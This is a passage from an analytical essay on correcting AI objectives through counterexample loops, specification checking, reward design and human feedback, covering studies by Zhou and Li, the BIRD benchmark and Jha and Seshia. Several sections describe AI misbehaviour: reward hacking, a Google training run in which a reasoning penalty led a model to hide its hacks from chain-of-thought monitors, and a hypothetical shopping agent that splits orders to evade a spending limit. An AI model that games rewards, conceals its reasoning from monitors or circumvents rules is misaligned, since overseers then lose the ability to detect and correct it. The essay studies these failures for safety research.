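A formal rule for one property can still help with the rest of an objective. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) combines such a rule with demonstrations in a loop modelled on CEGIS. In apprenticeship learning, software infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and finds a policy that matches them. As in Amin and colleagues' method, the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights ω.

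Experts usually demonstrate only successes, so the learner may learn nothing about what to avoid. Zhou and Li illustrate this with an agent that crosses an 8-by-8 grid containing some unsafe squares. Each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. They gave the learner 10,000 demonstrations, none of which entered an unsafe square. The resulting reward identified the goal but scored unsafe squares like ordinary ones, and the policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one within 64 steps.

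Their safety specification has the form

P≤p* [ true U≤64 unsafe ]

which means that the probability of reaching an unsafe square within 64 steps must be at most p*. One bad path cannot refute a statement like this. A counterexample is instead a set of failing paths whose probabilities add up to more than p*. If the limit is 5% and the likeliest failing paths have probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1%, it takes all three to refute the policy.

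For any policy or set of paths, write μ for the average total of each feature it collects, with later steps counting slightly less. The learner then chooses the weights ω, as a vector of length at most 1, to maximise the smallest value of

ω · [ k(μ_expert − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π′ − μ_fail) ]

where π and π′ range over the safe policies found so far and μ_fail over the counterexamples. The first term rewards features that the expert collects more of than the learner's policies do. The second rewards features that safe policies collect more of than the failing paths do. The number k sets the balance between imitation and safety, and the loop adjusts it.

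1. Start with any safe policy, however useless. Set k to 1, so that the learner only imitates, and set a floor for k at 0.
2. Choose ω and compute the best policy for the resulting reward.
3. Have a model checker, a type of verifier, calculate the policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state.
4. If the probability is too high, add the failing paths to the counterexamples and replace k with α × floor + (1 − α) × k. Return to step 2.
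5. If the policy is safe, add it to the safe set, make the current k the new floor and reset k to 1. Return to step 2.

Zhou and Li set α to 0.5, so each failure moves k halfway to the floor. Two failures take k from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If the next policy is safe, 0.25 becomes the floor and k returns to 1, and another failure takes it to 0.625. The loop ends when a safe policy comes close enough to the expert's features, or when k has almost reached the floor and the policy is still unsafe. In the second case, it outputs the safe policy it has found that is closest to the expert. The output is always safe in the model, and at least as close to the expert as the policy the loop started with.

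On the grid, the expert's own policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe square. Limiting that chance to 20% produced a policy with a 19.0% chance, and limiting it to 5% produced one with a 4.2% chance. The learned reward now gave the unsafe squares low scores, so the counterexamples had corrected the objective as well as the behaviour.

Zhou and Li also tested cart-pole and mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In their cart-pole, the agent breaks the safety rule if the pole leans at least 20 degrees while the cart is well off centre on the same side. In mountain car, the rule is a speed limit near both edges. The table shows some of their results.

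| Task | Policy | Probability of breaking the rule | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (more steps are better) | Imitation only | 49.1% | 165 |
| | Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| | Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| | Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| | Safest possible | 0% | 8 |
| Mountain car (fewer steps are better) | Imitation only | 69.2% | 54 |
| | Limit of 60% | 43.4% | 57 |
| | Limit of 30% | 18.9% | 64 |
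| | Limit of 20% | 4.9% | never reached the top |
| | Safest possible | 0% | never reached the top |

Moderate limits made the policies much safer with a fairly small loss in performance, but strict ones made them much worse at the task. The safest cart-pole policy lets the pole fall while the cart stays near the middle. This satisfies the formal rule perfectly, and only the demonstrations show that the pole is supposed to stay up.

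The model checker computed these probabilities from a model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, because they did not have the equations of motion for these two tasks. In the real simulator, they measured the number of steps but not how often the policies broke the rule.

### Repairing a trained policy

A verifier can also help correct a policy without changing its reward. Boetius and Leue (2024) describe the general loop in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*. It alternates between finding starting states that lead to unsafe behavior and changing the policy so that they no longer do. If the search uses a verifier that can determine whether the policy is correct, the policy is safe once the loop ends, but the loop may not end.

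König and colleagues built a loop of this kind for decision-tree policies, which choose an action through a series of tests, such as whether the cart's speed is above some number. Their verifier groups nearby states into regions and moves each region forward one step at a time, splitting it wherever the tree would choose different actions. The computed regions are slightly too large, so a finding of "safe" is a proof, but a reported failure can be a false alarm. False alarms were rare in mountain car, where 98.6% of the starting regions the verifier could not prove safe contained a real failure.

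When the verifier finds a failure, the software traces it back to earlier states. Training from the failure itself would be useless because the pole is already falling by then. Half of the new training episodes start from the earlier states, and the rest start normally.

In König and colleagues' version of mountain car, a policy had to reach the top within 200 steps from every allowed starting position. None of the 12 original policies met this requirement, and on average the verifier could prove success for only 55.7% of the starting regions. König and colleagues repaired each policy five times with different random seeds. Within five rounds, 53 of the 60 runs produced a policy that provably met the requirement. When they ran the same loop without training on the counterexamples, 46 of 60 runs succeeded. Most of the benefit therefore came from further training and repeated checking, but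 the counterexamples still helped.

In cart-pole, the average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The version without counterexamples reached 85.2 and took ten rounds to match the full method's result after two. No run produced a proof covering all 200 steps, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

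In November 2026, König and colleagues could not complete a 200-step proof for a cart-pole, even though four numbers describe its state and they knew exactly how it moves. The guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind would cover systems that deal with people and open-ended tasks. They expected AI to make proofs easier to find, but a better prover would still need a statement of what to prove.

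### Whether the specification says what was meant

The main objection to relying on a verifier is that someone still has to check the specification. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that has to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. A language model wrote 30 formal specifications of this task, and only five were right. The most common specification, written eight times, accepted −1 as an answer for every list. A program that always returned −1 would pass verification against it, much as the cart that drops its pole satisfies Zhou and Li's safety rule.

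Even measuring how often machine-written specifications are right is hard. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues asked six models to specify 164 short programming tasks. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted every correct example, an average of 756 per task, and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of tasks. But specifications written by experts, which took several person-weeks to write and cross-check, passed the first half of this test only 30% of the time, because the proving model often failed to find the proofs. The 28% pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how many specifications were wrong. Yang and colleagues also warn that experts can overlook subtle errors, so having them review every specification would be slow and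 inconclusive.

Another problem arises when the program might be wrong too. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs people had written for programming contests. They gave each program and its English requirement to three models, without saying whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should let a correct program pass and make a faulty one fail.

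On the correct programs, 18.47% of the specifications passed verification. Wang and colleagues then had the model work first from the requirement alone and then revise its specification in response to the verifier's results, which raised the pass rate to 24.27%. A specification that demands too little can also pass, so these figures are not exactly rates of faithfulness.

For the faulty programs, Wang and colleagues used test cases to estimate which specifications matched the requirement. The longer procedure raised the share that matched from 24.95% to 29.49%, and all three models did better than with the basic prompt. But the revisions did not help every model, and GPT-5.5's share fell from 28.35% before them to 27.80% after. The researchers suggest that continued revision can bring a specification closer to what the faulty code does. With the basic prompt, 185 of 2,709 specifications accepted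 a faulty program, and the researchers classed 111 of these as having followed the program's mistake. When a candidate and a specification disagree, either could be wrong, so revising the specification until the two agree may remove the requirement it was supposed to enforce.

Specifications written from the correct code alone, without a stated requirement, passed more often (22.73%), as expected, since a specification that restates the program is the easiest to prove. Informal reasoning did surprisingly well by comparison. When GPT-5.5 reasoned in ordinary English about a subset of 557 programs, it recognised 87.5% of the correct ones and approved only 6.4% of the faulty ones.

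Current systems may well do better, because newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. But contest problems come with unusually precise descriptions, and few people could describe what they want from a personal agent so exactly.

Dai and colleagues try to check specifications without asking a person. Models can repeat the same mistake, as the −1 example shows, so the most common of many model-written versions may be wrong. The team's software instead cuts ten trial specifications into fragments and turns these into the vocabularies of two small formal languages. It chooses the cuts so that no trial specification has the same structure in both. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the software accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

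With Qwen3.6-Flash in its reasoning mode, 81% of the accepted specifications passed correctness tests on an easier set of tasks, and 69% on a harder set. The simpler method of taking the most common version gave 70% and 61%. But across three model settings, the method accepted a specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, compared with 73% and 49% for the simpler method. Some of these refusals were justified, since the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones. Shared mistakes remained, however, and 39% of the method's failures were wrong specifications that it accepted.

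One disagreement between the two languages came from a gap in the task description. The program had to check whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, appears inside the first, but the description did not cover empty words. Only the user can decide what the answer should be when the second word is empty. All ten specifications in one language required "true" in that case, while eight of ten in the other required "false".

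### Judging cases instead of formulas

Users can help check a specification without reading a formula. Software can turn the specification into concrete cases that it allows or forbids, which users can then judge. Alloy, a formal language for describing structures such as who teaches which course, can draw these cases as diagrams. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) notes that showing them to someone who knows the subject helps expose errors and unclear requirements. But this takes up that person's time whenever the specification changes, so the paper tests whether GPT-5 can write reusable cases from requirements written in English.

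In one study, researchers prompted a language model for three cases that satisfied each of 43 requirements and three that violated each one. When the prompt included several examples, 247 of the 258 cases (96%) were valid. The researchers then ran the cases against thousands of wrong specifications that students had written. One case of each type missed 38% of the wrong specifications on average, but five of each missed only 6.4%. These averages cover only requirements for which every generated case was valid, which probably leaves out some of the hardest ones.

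Many of the invalid cases came from the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 and many students took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, but it was meant to refer to professors who teach a course together. A model that misreads a requirement can write a wrong specification and then write test cases that agree with it, so someone who knows what the requirement means has to look at the cases at some point.

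Dai and colleagues mention recent work by Mendoza and others that does this efficiently by asking users to judge examples on which candidate specifications disagree. He and Dragan chose driving scenes for their designers on much the same principle. The reply to the objection is another counterexample loop with a human judge, but with a specification as the candidate instead of a policy. The judge can still miss failures, but each correction has a wider effect because it applies to every policy that the verifier later checks.

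Suppose the shopping agent's specification requires it to ask the person before any single purchase above 60 dollars. The agent could evade this rule by splitting orders, but software could show the person an example, such as three 50-dollar orders placed on the same afternoon. If the person finds this unacceptable, they can change the rule to limit each day's total, and a verifier can check future agents against the new rule before they spend anything. This works only if the software happens to produce that case.

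## The case that correction fixes only the failures people see

When people correct an agent by objecting to its behaviour, each correction removes the behaviour they objected to. Critics argue that the rest of the objective can stay as wrong as it was, so the agent's next failure will be one that nobody has ruled out yet. Each round makes the agent look better to the person correcting it, even if its objective is no closer to what that person wants. The criticism also applies to formal specifications that people repair one bad case at a time.

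### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, gave the argument its best-known form in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. The entry describes an AI whose objective is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it works out that heroin makes people happy and plans to give them some. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which it gives people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it looks into inventing a new one. They then find a way to describe drugging people in general and penalise that, so it plans to pay humans to do the drugging, and later to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the rubbish. The problem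 seems fixed until the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit and discovers that it can alter people's brains directly.

In symbols, the AI maximises a utility function Uᵢ and arrives at a plan Xᵢ that the programmers dislike. They add a penalty term Pᵢ, which gives

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

and the AI's behaviour becomes acceptable. Then its range of possible plans widens, and the new best plan, Xᵢ₊₁, is a close relative of Xᵢ that differs just enough to avoid the penalty.

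*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains this resemblance. The AI attempted the banned behaviour because it scored highly, and similar behaviour will probably score highly for the same reasons. Suppose that n bad plans score better than the best acceptable one. If each penalty rules out a single plan, the programmers need n penalties before the AI does anything acceptable, and n grows as the AI becomes able to think of more plans.

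Yudkowsky limits this claim to systems that meet three conditions. First, the AI has to be searching for whatever scores best, so that blocking one option sends it to the next. Second, it has to work in a domain too rich for anyone to list all the near-equivalents of a blocked option. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is a near-equivalent. Third, the objective must still be wrong. Chess is too complicated to search exhaustively, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching its objective.

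The evidence offered for this is partly an analogy with people. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to the closest one that is still legal. Yudkowsky also argues that a few labelled examples would not be enough to teach an AI what to avoid. The set of molecules covered by the single word "poisonous" has an extremely complicated boundary, and he expects "the kind of happiness we don't mean" to be at least as complicated. He would rather have an AI choose from strategies that people have approved than from everything they haven't yet banned. But an AI restricted in this way may be able to do very little, like the shopping agent that was safe but nearly useless because it bought only items of up to 20 dollars from top-rated sellers.

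### A solver that learns from each correction

Christiano agreed in a comment on the entry that maximising an explicit objective with an ad hoc penalty attached "looks totally doomed", and therefore thought few sensible people would try it. He saw the problem as an argument against building AI systems around explicitly written goals. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives, such as agents that do whatever a person would approve of, would also end up maximising something over a rich set of plans.

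A counterexample loop falls somewhere between the two. It produces an explicit objective that training then maximises, so it can't avoid the problem in the way Christiano describes. But its solver refits the objective after each objection, whereas Yudkowsky's programmers only add a penalty. The shopping agent that split a 150-dollar order to stay within a 60-dollar limit shows most clearly how much this refitting helps.

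There are 91 ways to divide 150 dollars into three orders of whole-dollar amounts, none above 60. If the software banned only the exact split in each complaint, the person might have to complain 91 times, and the agent could then try four orders. Suppose instead that the solver has the sketch *ask before spending more than 60 dollars in total within ?1*. The hole can be one purchase, one day, one week or one month, and the person has a monthly limit in mind. A complaint about three 50-dollar orders in one afternoon eliminates the per-purchase rule, which blocks all 91 splits within a single day. The agent then spreads its orders over three days and, after a second complaint, over three weeks. A third complaint leaves only the monthly rule.

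The agent still moved to the nearest unblocked strategy twice, but it couldn't go on doing so, because each complaint removed one of only four rules. Amin and colleagues' guarantee generalizes this result. It limits the number of mistakes however many plans the agent can think of, even though every new task may bring new actions. A growing range of plans is therefore not enough to keep the failures coming. But the guarantee requires a reward whose features cover what the person cares about, and Yudkowsky doubts anyone can supply one. For example, if the shopping agent starts paying with the person's loyalty points, none of the four rules counts that as spending.

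The example also poses a problem for defenders of correction, because the complaints removed the obvious versions of the failure first and left one that was harder to notice. Three orders in one afternoon stand out on a list of receipts, but three orders over three weeks look like ordinary shopping. This happened even though nothing in the agent's objective rewards it for hiding. If the person had missed the three-week version, the loop would have stopped there.

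Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repaired rewards did well against reward hacking, but the insulin reward eventually failed under much longer training. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that a stronger search reaches failures a weaker one did not, although one task is not enough to establish it.

### What designers learn from a failure

The argument so far assumes that people draw the right lesson from the failures they do see. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, when experts still wrote most reward functions by hand. The natural measure of a task is often 1 for success and 0 for failure, but an agent that almost never succeeds learns very little from it. Developers therefore reward progress instead, and adjust the reward by trial and error until the trained agent performs well.

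Booth and colleagues first showed in computational experiments that a reward can overfit the learning algorithm, meaning that it works well with the algorithm and settings the developer used while adjusting it, and less well with others. They then ran a controlled observation study, in which experts designed rewards under conditions meant to resemble their normal work, and found the same kind of overfitting. The experts had corrected their rewards for one way of training, so anyone who later trained on those rewards with a better algorithm, as developers routinely do, could not count on the corrections still working.

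The study also found that experts typically reason about rewards by judging how good each action is compared with the others in the same situation. This is a mistake because a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole task. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for reaching the customer's door, which ends the task, and 1 point for every step it spends within a metre of the door. Both numbers seem reasonable, since arriving is much better than being close, but a robot that waits beside the door for 50 steps collects 50 points. A designer who sees this may lower the reward for being near the door without noticing that the reasoning behind it was wrong.

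### Better scores without a better objective

Language models now do much of this trial and error. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* put 14 published methods into a common framework called BIRD so that researchers could compare them fairly. In each round, a model writes one or more candidate rewards. Software then trains a policy on each, chooses which rewards to keep and gives the model feedback for the next round.

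The BIRD team compared six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight candidates.

| Method | How it searches | What ranks the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the best reward found and revises it | The simulator's own score |
| REvolve | Breeds several separate populations of rewards | The simulator's own score |
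| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of revisions and can return to earlier branches | The simulator's own score |
| R* | Swaps components between rewards and refits their numbers | The simulator's own score |
| CARD | Revises one reward per round | Nothing, though the model sees the score |
| RDA | Divides the task into subtasks and keeps the best reward | A model's rating of video frames |

The tasks came from four collections. Meta-World has a robot arm handling objects, MuJoCo has simple bodies learning to move, and Assistax has a robot caring for a patient. HumanoidBench supplied the walking and crawling tasks. REvolve did best on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. None of the other methods consistently beat another.

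The team then tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the saved version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the model
- ranking the candidates by whether the policy succeeded at the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work

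Neither tips on reward design nor separate feedback on each component of the reward made a clear difference, though an experienced designer might well expect both to help. This result suggests that people's ideas about how to correct a reward are often unreliable, at least for the robot tasks tested here.

More rounds brought diminishing returns. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and in later rounds the model mainly adjusted the weights. In program synthesis terms, the model wrote a sketch in the first round and then worked mainly on filling its holes. Correction still helped on some tasks. In a separate experiment, the team had Eureka produce 16 candidates for each of the ten Meta-World tasks and varied the number per round. This number hardly mattered on seven tasks, but on the other three, producing all 16 at once with no feedback gave the worst results.

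The policies improved, but the rewards generally did not get closer to the right one. The researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the reward that came with the simulator, which served as the right one. A distance of 0 means that the two lead to the same best policies, and a random reward on Meta-World scores about 0.65. Three of the four methods tested began at around 0.2 and stayed there. In 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly between the first round and the last in only one, and rose in ten.

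Better behaviour in the observed cases is therefore poor evidence that the loop is recovering a particular objective. The new rewards weren't necessarily bad, because the simulator's reward is only one way of describing the task and a different reward can produce equally good behaviour. But the distances came from states that a competent policy visits, so they don't show what the rewards would encourage elsewhere.

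### What the raters could see

Two of the researchers also watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated how fully the policy in each clip completed its task. The table compares their ratings with the simulators' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Correlation between rating and score | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
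| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

With only two raters, the exact correlations mean little, and the interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76. But the two weakest correlations are worth considering separately, because the raters' judgments differed from the scores in opposite directions.

On HumanoidBench, the raters' judgments were much harsher than the simulator's scores. The scores were wrong, as with the nine high-scoring but unnatural policies, and people saw this immediately, so correction by a human judge should work well here.

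On Assistax, the raters judged the robot more favorably than the simulator did. The robot's arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. Force is even harder to judge from video. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the simulator's standard reward, yet at one point it pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. This would cause a real patient severe pain. Even a careful person correcting that robot from video could repeatedly approve its behavior.

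Replacing the human raters with a model does not solve this. The researchers compared Claude Opus 5's ratings with the same scores. The human ratings differed from the score by about 0.23 on average at every score level. The model was equally accurate on low-scoring policies, but its average error was about 0.42 on high-scoring ones. A loop that relies on such a judge therefore gets its least reliable feedback once its policies are good.

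### A penalty on the wording

In these robot tasks, people overlooked failures that the cameras did not show. Training can also remove the signs people use to recognise a failure. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use software to scan that text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training usually rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

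*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally broke this separation by letting a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to the model's written reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

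Suppose the run began with 100 hacks and the 26% rise reflects their true number, so it ended with 126. Hacks the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The fall in vocabulary was therefore much larger than any fall in hacks the model mentioned. A developer who monitored only the words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

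Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of r, an honest attempt earns h, and a grader that reads the model's reasoning subtracts p whenever the model mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | r − p |
| Takes the shortcut and does not mention it | r |
| Makes an honest attempt | h |

If r is greater than h, taking the shortcut without mentioning it earns the most reward, and raising p makes no difference. The penalty was meant to discourage taking the shortcut, but it applied to mentioning it, which is much easier to change. In Yudkowsky's terms, taking the same shortcut without comment is the nearest unblocked strategy. A real grader may also spot some shortcuts from the solution itself, which would make silence less rewarding than it is in this simple version.

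In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but it is not evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

OpenAI also discovered that it had been grading written reasoning by mistake, but it presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is more critical of Anthropic, and warns that such incidents can give developers a misleading picture of how well their models behave. It adds that if developers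 use an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, the new model may partly inherit the habit of concealment.

### Widening what the judge sees

Defenders of correction can accept these results and reply that the judges saw too little. One remedy is to search for failures before they occur. He and Dragan's system did this for driving by choosing roads on which the plausible rewards conflicted. The BIRD researchers used an easier method when they scripted the hopping and rocking robots that HumanoidBench's rewards scored so highly. Each absurd policy that scores well is a counterexample. Anyone who writes a reward can run such a test before training, but someone has to think of the right policies to script.

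Designers can also hold back some cases while they correct the reward and use them only for testing. This works well against the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. The BIRD team built two new methods from simple design choices, tuning one on four Meta-World tasks and leaving the other untuned. The two ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and still did when the researchers excluded the seven tasks used at any point in development. But neither method produced policies that were both consistently successful and natural on Assistax or HumanoidBench. The held-out tasks used the same kind of score as the others, so testing on them could not show what that score left out. Held-out cases help much less when the judge misses the same thing in every case.

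The best reply, at least for the failures described here, is to judge outcomes as well as appearances. The BIRD researchers recommend giving a model that judges video the relevant measurements, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed, and both of their own methods include such measurements. A force sensor would have exposed the scratching robot at once. Google could count the unmentioned hacks only because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Without that penalty, the reasoning works like a held-out case, because training has not directly pushed it to look good.

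For the shopping agent, the equivalent is a monthly total printed above the receipts. Three 50-dollar orders over three weeks each look harmless, but a total of 150 dollars does not. Critics can answer that people usually add such a figure after a failure has shown they need it, which makes the list of things to measure another list of patches. That is fair, but a total catches every way of splitting an order within the month, including those neither the person nor the agent has thought of yet.

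## Whether the loop stops, and what stopping proves

The patching has to end in one simple case, although critics of correction expect it never to. In that case, the sketch has a finite number of completions, the oracle's answers are true, and the solver proposes only completions that fit every answer so far. Each counterexample then removes at least the candidate it refutes, so the solver must eventually reach a candidate that survives or run out of candidates. The shopping rule had 25 completions, one of which was right, so the person could have made at most 24 objections, and three were enough.

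A limit of this kind can be too large to be useful. A hole for a decimal number has finitely many possible values on a computer, but typically 2⁶⁴ of them, and a sketch can have many holes. A loop that is guaranteed to end may therefore still run for longer than a human lifetime.

The argument also fails if the solver keeps no record of earlier answers. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a language model writes code that must reproduce a sample of recorded transitions. In each round of revision, the model receives the task, its current code and the current failures, but not its earlier attempts. It could therefore fix one failure by reintroducing another, and repeat this indefinitely. The loop is certain to end only because the researchers capped revisions, usually at five.

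### Being right without knowing it

Programs can be of any length and rules can have any number of exceptions, so some sketches have infinitely many completions. Jha and Seshia study this case by treating a program as the set of behaviours it allows and numbering every possible behaviour, for instance in order of length. The target is one set from a family the solver knows. In each round the solver receives an approved case, a number in the target, and proposes a candidate set. The oracle then looks for a failure, a number in the candidate but not in the target. Every number in the target eventually appears as an approved case.

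Their standard of success is learning in the limit, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. The solver succeeds if, after some finite number of rounds, its candidate is the target and never changes again. This has to happen whatever order the approved cases arrive in and whichever valid failures the oracle returns. But the solver doesn't have to detect that it has finished.

Suppose the shopping agent may use certain shops without asking, and its candidate is always the list of shops the person has approved so far. If the person likes nine shops, the agent has the right list once the ninth has come up, but it cannot tell whether a tenth will come up next year. Jha and Seshia's oracle signals when it has no approved cases left to give, which most people could not do.

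### Which failures the oracle reports

An oracle often has a choice of failures to report, and Jha and Seshia ask whether the choice affects what a solver can learn. They compare an oracle that may report any failure with three others. One always reports the smallest failure. Another reports only failures below a fixed size, as many verifiers do to keep searches manageable. The third reports only failures smaller than the largest approved case so far. The table compares each with the oracle that may report any failure, where "more power" means the ability to learn more families of targets.

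| What the oracle reports | If the solver remembers every answer | If the solver has limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest failure | Same power | Same power |
| Only failures below a fixed size | Less power | Less power |
| Only failures smaller than the largest approved case | Less power | Each can learn families that the other cannot |

The smallest failure shows exactly where a candidate starts to go wrong, but an oracle that provides it doesn't make any more targets learnable, because a solver can find the smallest failure itself. Suppose the candidate allows any purchase up to 100 dollars and the person objects to one of 90. The solver can then test the same rule with a limit of 45. If the person still has an objection, the smallest failure is at 45 dollars or below, and otherwise it is above 45. By halving the range each time, the solver finds the smallest failure in at most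 seven questions, which the oracle would save.

Hiding some failures does reduce what a solver can learn. In Jha and Seshia's example, the target is the set of all numbers up to some limit i. If the oracle may report any failure, the solver can propose "up to 0", then "up to 1", and continue until a proposal fails. The first failure comes at "up to i + 1", so the limit must be i. But if the oracle reports only failures smaller than the largest approved case, it never reports anything, because every approved case is at most i and every failure is above i. The solver would get no counterexample even if it proposed the set of all numbers.

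Jha and Seshia conclude that this solver cannot find the target. Their example doesn't quite establish that, because the solver also sees the approved cases. It could always propose "up to the largest approved case so far", which would be right once i came up. The conclusion does hold if the family also includes the set of all numbers and the solver is never told when the approved cases have run out. A solver that settles on "all numbers" will then be wrong if there is a limit, and one that keeps guessing the largest case so far will keep changing its answer forever if there is none. No strategy avoids both problems. The example also shows the drawback of limiting counterexamples to a fixed size, since an oracle that reports only failures below 1,000 can't help the solver find a limit of 1,000 or more.

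The oracle that checks only cases up to the size of the largest approved one comes from industrial practice, where engineers often simulate a design for about as long as the runs they already know to be good. Developers could easily test AI agents the same way, although this parallel is an interpretation, since Jha and Seshia write about programs. Suppose a team has approved an agent's work on tasks lasting up to a day, and tests each new version on tasks no longer than that. An agent that goes wrong only after a week would pass every test, as would the shopping agent that spread one order over three weeks. Adding a fixed period to the tests, such as one more day, may not help, because Jha and Seshia's argument still works with minor changes. It would be safer to base the length of the tests on how long the agent will run in use.

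Oddly, this restriction can help a solver with limited memory. Such a solver may have to recover approved cases it no longer stores by querying possible cases one at a time, with no way to determine when to stop. With the restricted oracle, it can find a stopping point by querying known failures in increasing order of size until the oracle stops reporting them. It has then passed the largest approved case and needs to check only smaller cases. This matters little in practice for correcting agents, since a developer can save the list of approved cases.

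### Repairs that never catch up

Jha and Seshia's cases are whole numbers, so there are only finitely many below any given one. The inputs and parameters of a neural network vary continuously. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether the loop still ends when it repairs a trained network to meet a formal specification. They express the task as

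minimise J(θ), subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every input x

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, J(θ) measures how badly the network does its normal job, and g(θ, x) is negative if the network violates the specification on input x. This is a robust optimisation problem, where the aim is to find the best choice that satisfies a condition in every possible case. In each round, the solver imposes the condition only for the inputs found so far and finds the θ with the lowest J(θ). If the loop ends and the solver found the true minimum, no other repair that meets the specification can have a lower J(θ), because the final θ satisfies every condition and had the lowest J(θ) even when only some of them were imposed.

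Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single artificial neurons, when the specification is linear and the inputs are bounded. The worst violation can then always be found at a corner of the region of allowed inputs, and there are only finitely many corners. For full neural networks with bounded inputs, they left the question open. For unbounded inputs, they show that the loop can run for ever even though a solution exists. The simplest version of their example has one parameter and requires that

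max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every number x

The cost is max(0, −θ). Any θ of −1 or less meets the requirement, because the second term is then at least 1. But negative values of θ have a positive cost and all other values have zero cost, so the solver might start at θ = 0. The verifier finds that x = 0 fails. Setting θ = 1 fixes this at zero cost, but then x = 1 fails. Setting θ = 2 fixes both, but then x = 2 fails. The loop can continue this way forever, with each new θ fixing all the earlier failures but failing at a larger x.

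This is much like the series of patches in Yudkowsky's story about the AI that wants to make people happy. The repairs that carry no penalty all lie in the wrong direction, and no finite list of failures will lead the solver to a repair in the other direction. A person correcting an agent could be in the same position if each complaint adds another exception to a rule that needs a different structure.

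The loop may never stop, even with bounded inputs, if the verifier can return any failure instead of the worst one. Suppose θ must be at least as large as every x from 0 to 1, and smaller values of θ are preferred. The answer is θ = 1. But the verifier might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. The solver raises θ to each of these values in turn and never gets past 1/2. If the verifier had returned the worst failure, x = 1, one correction would have been enough.

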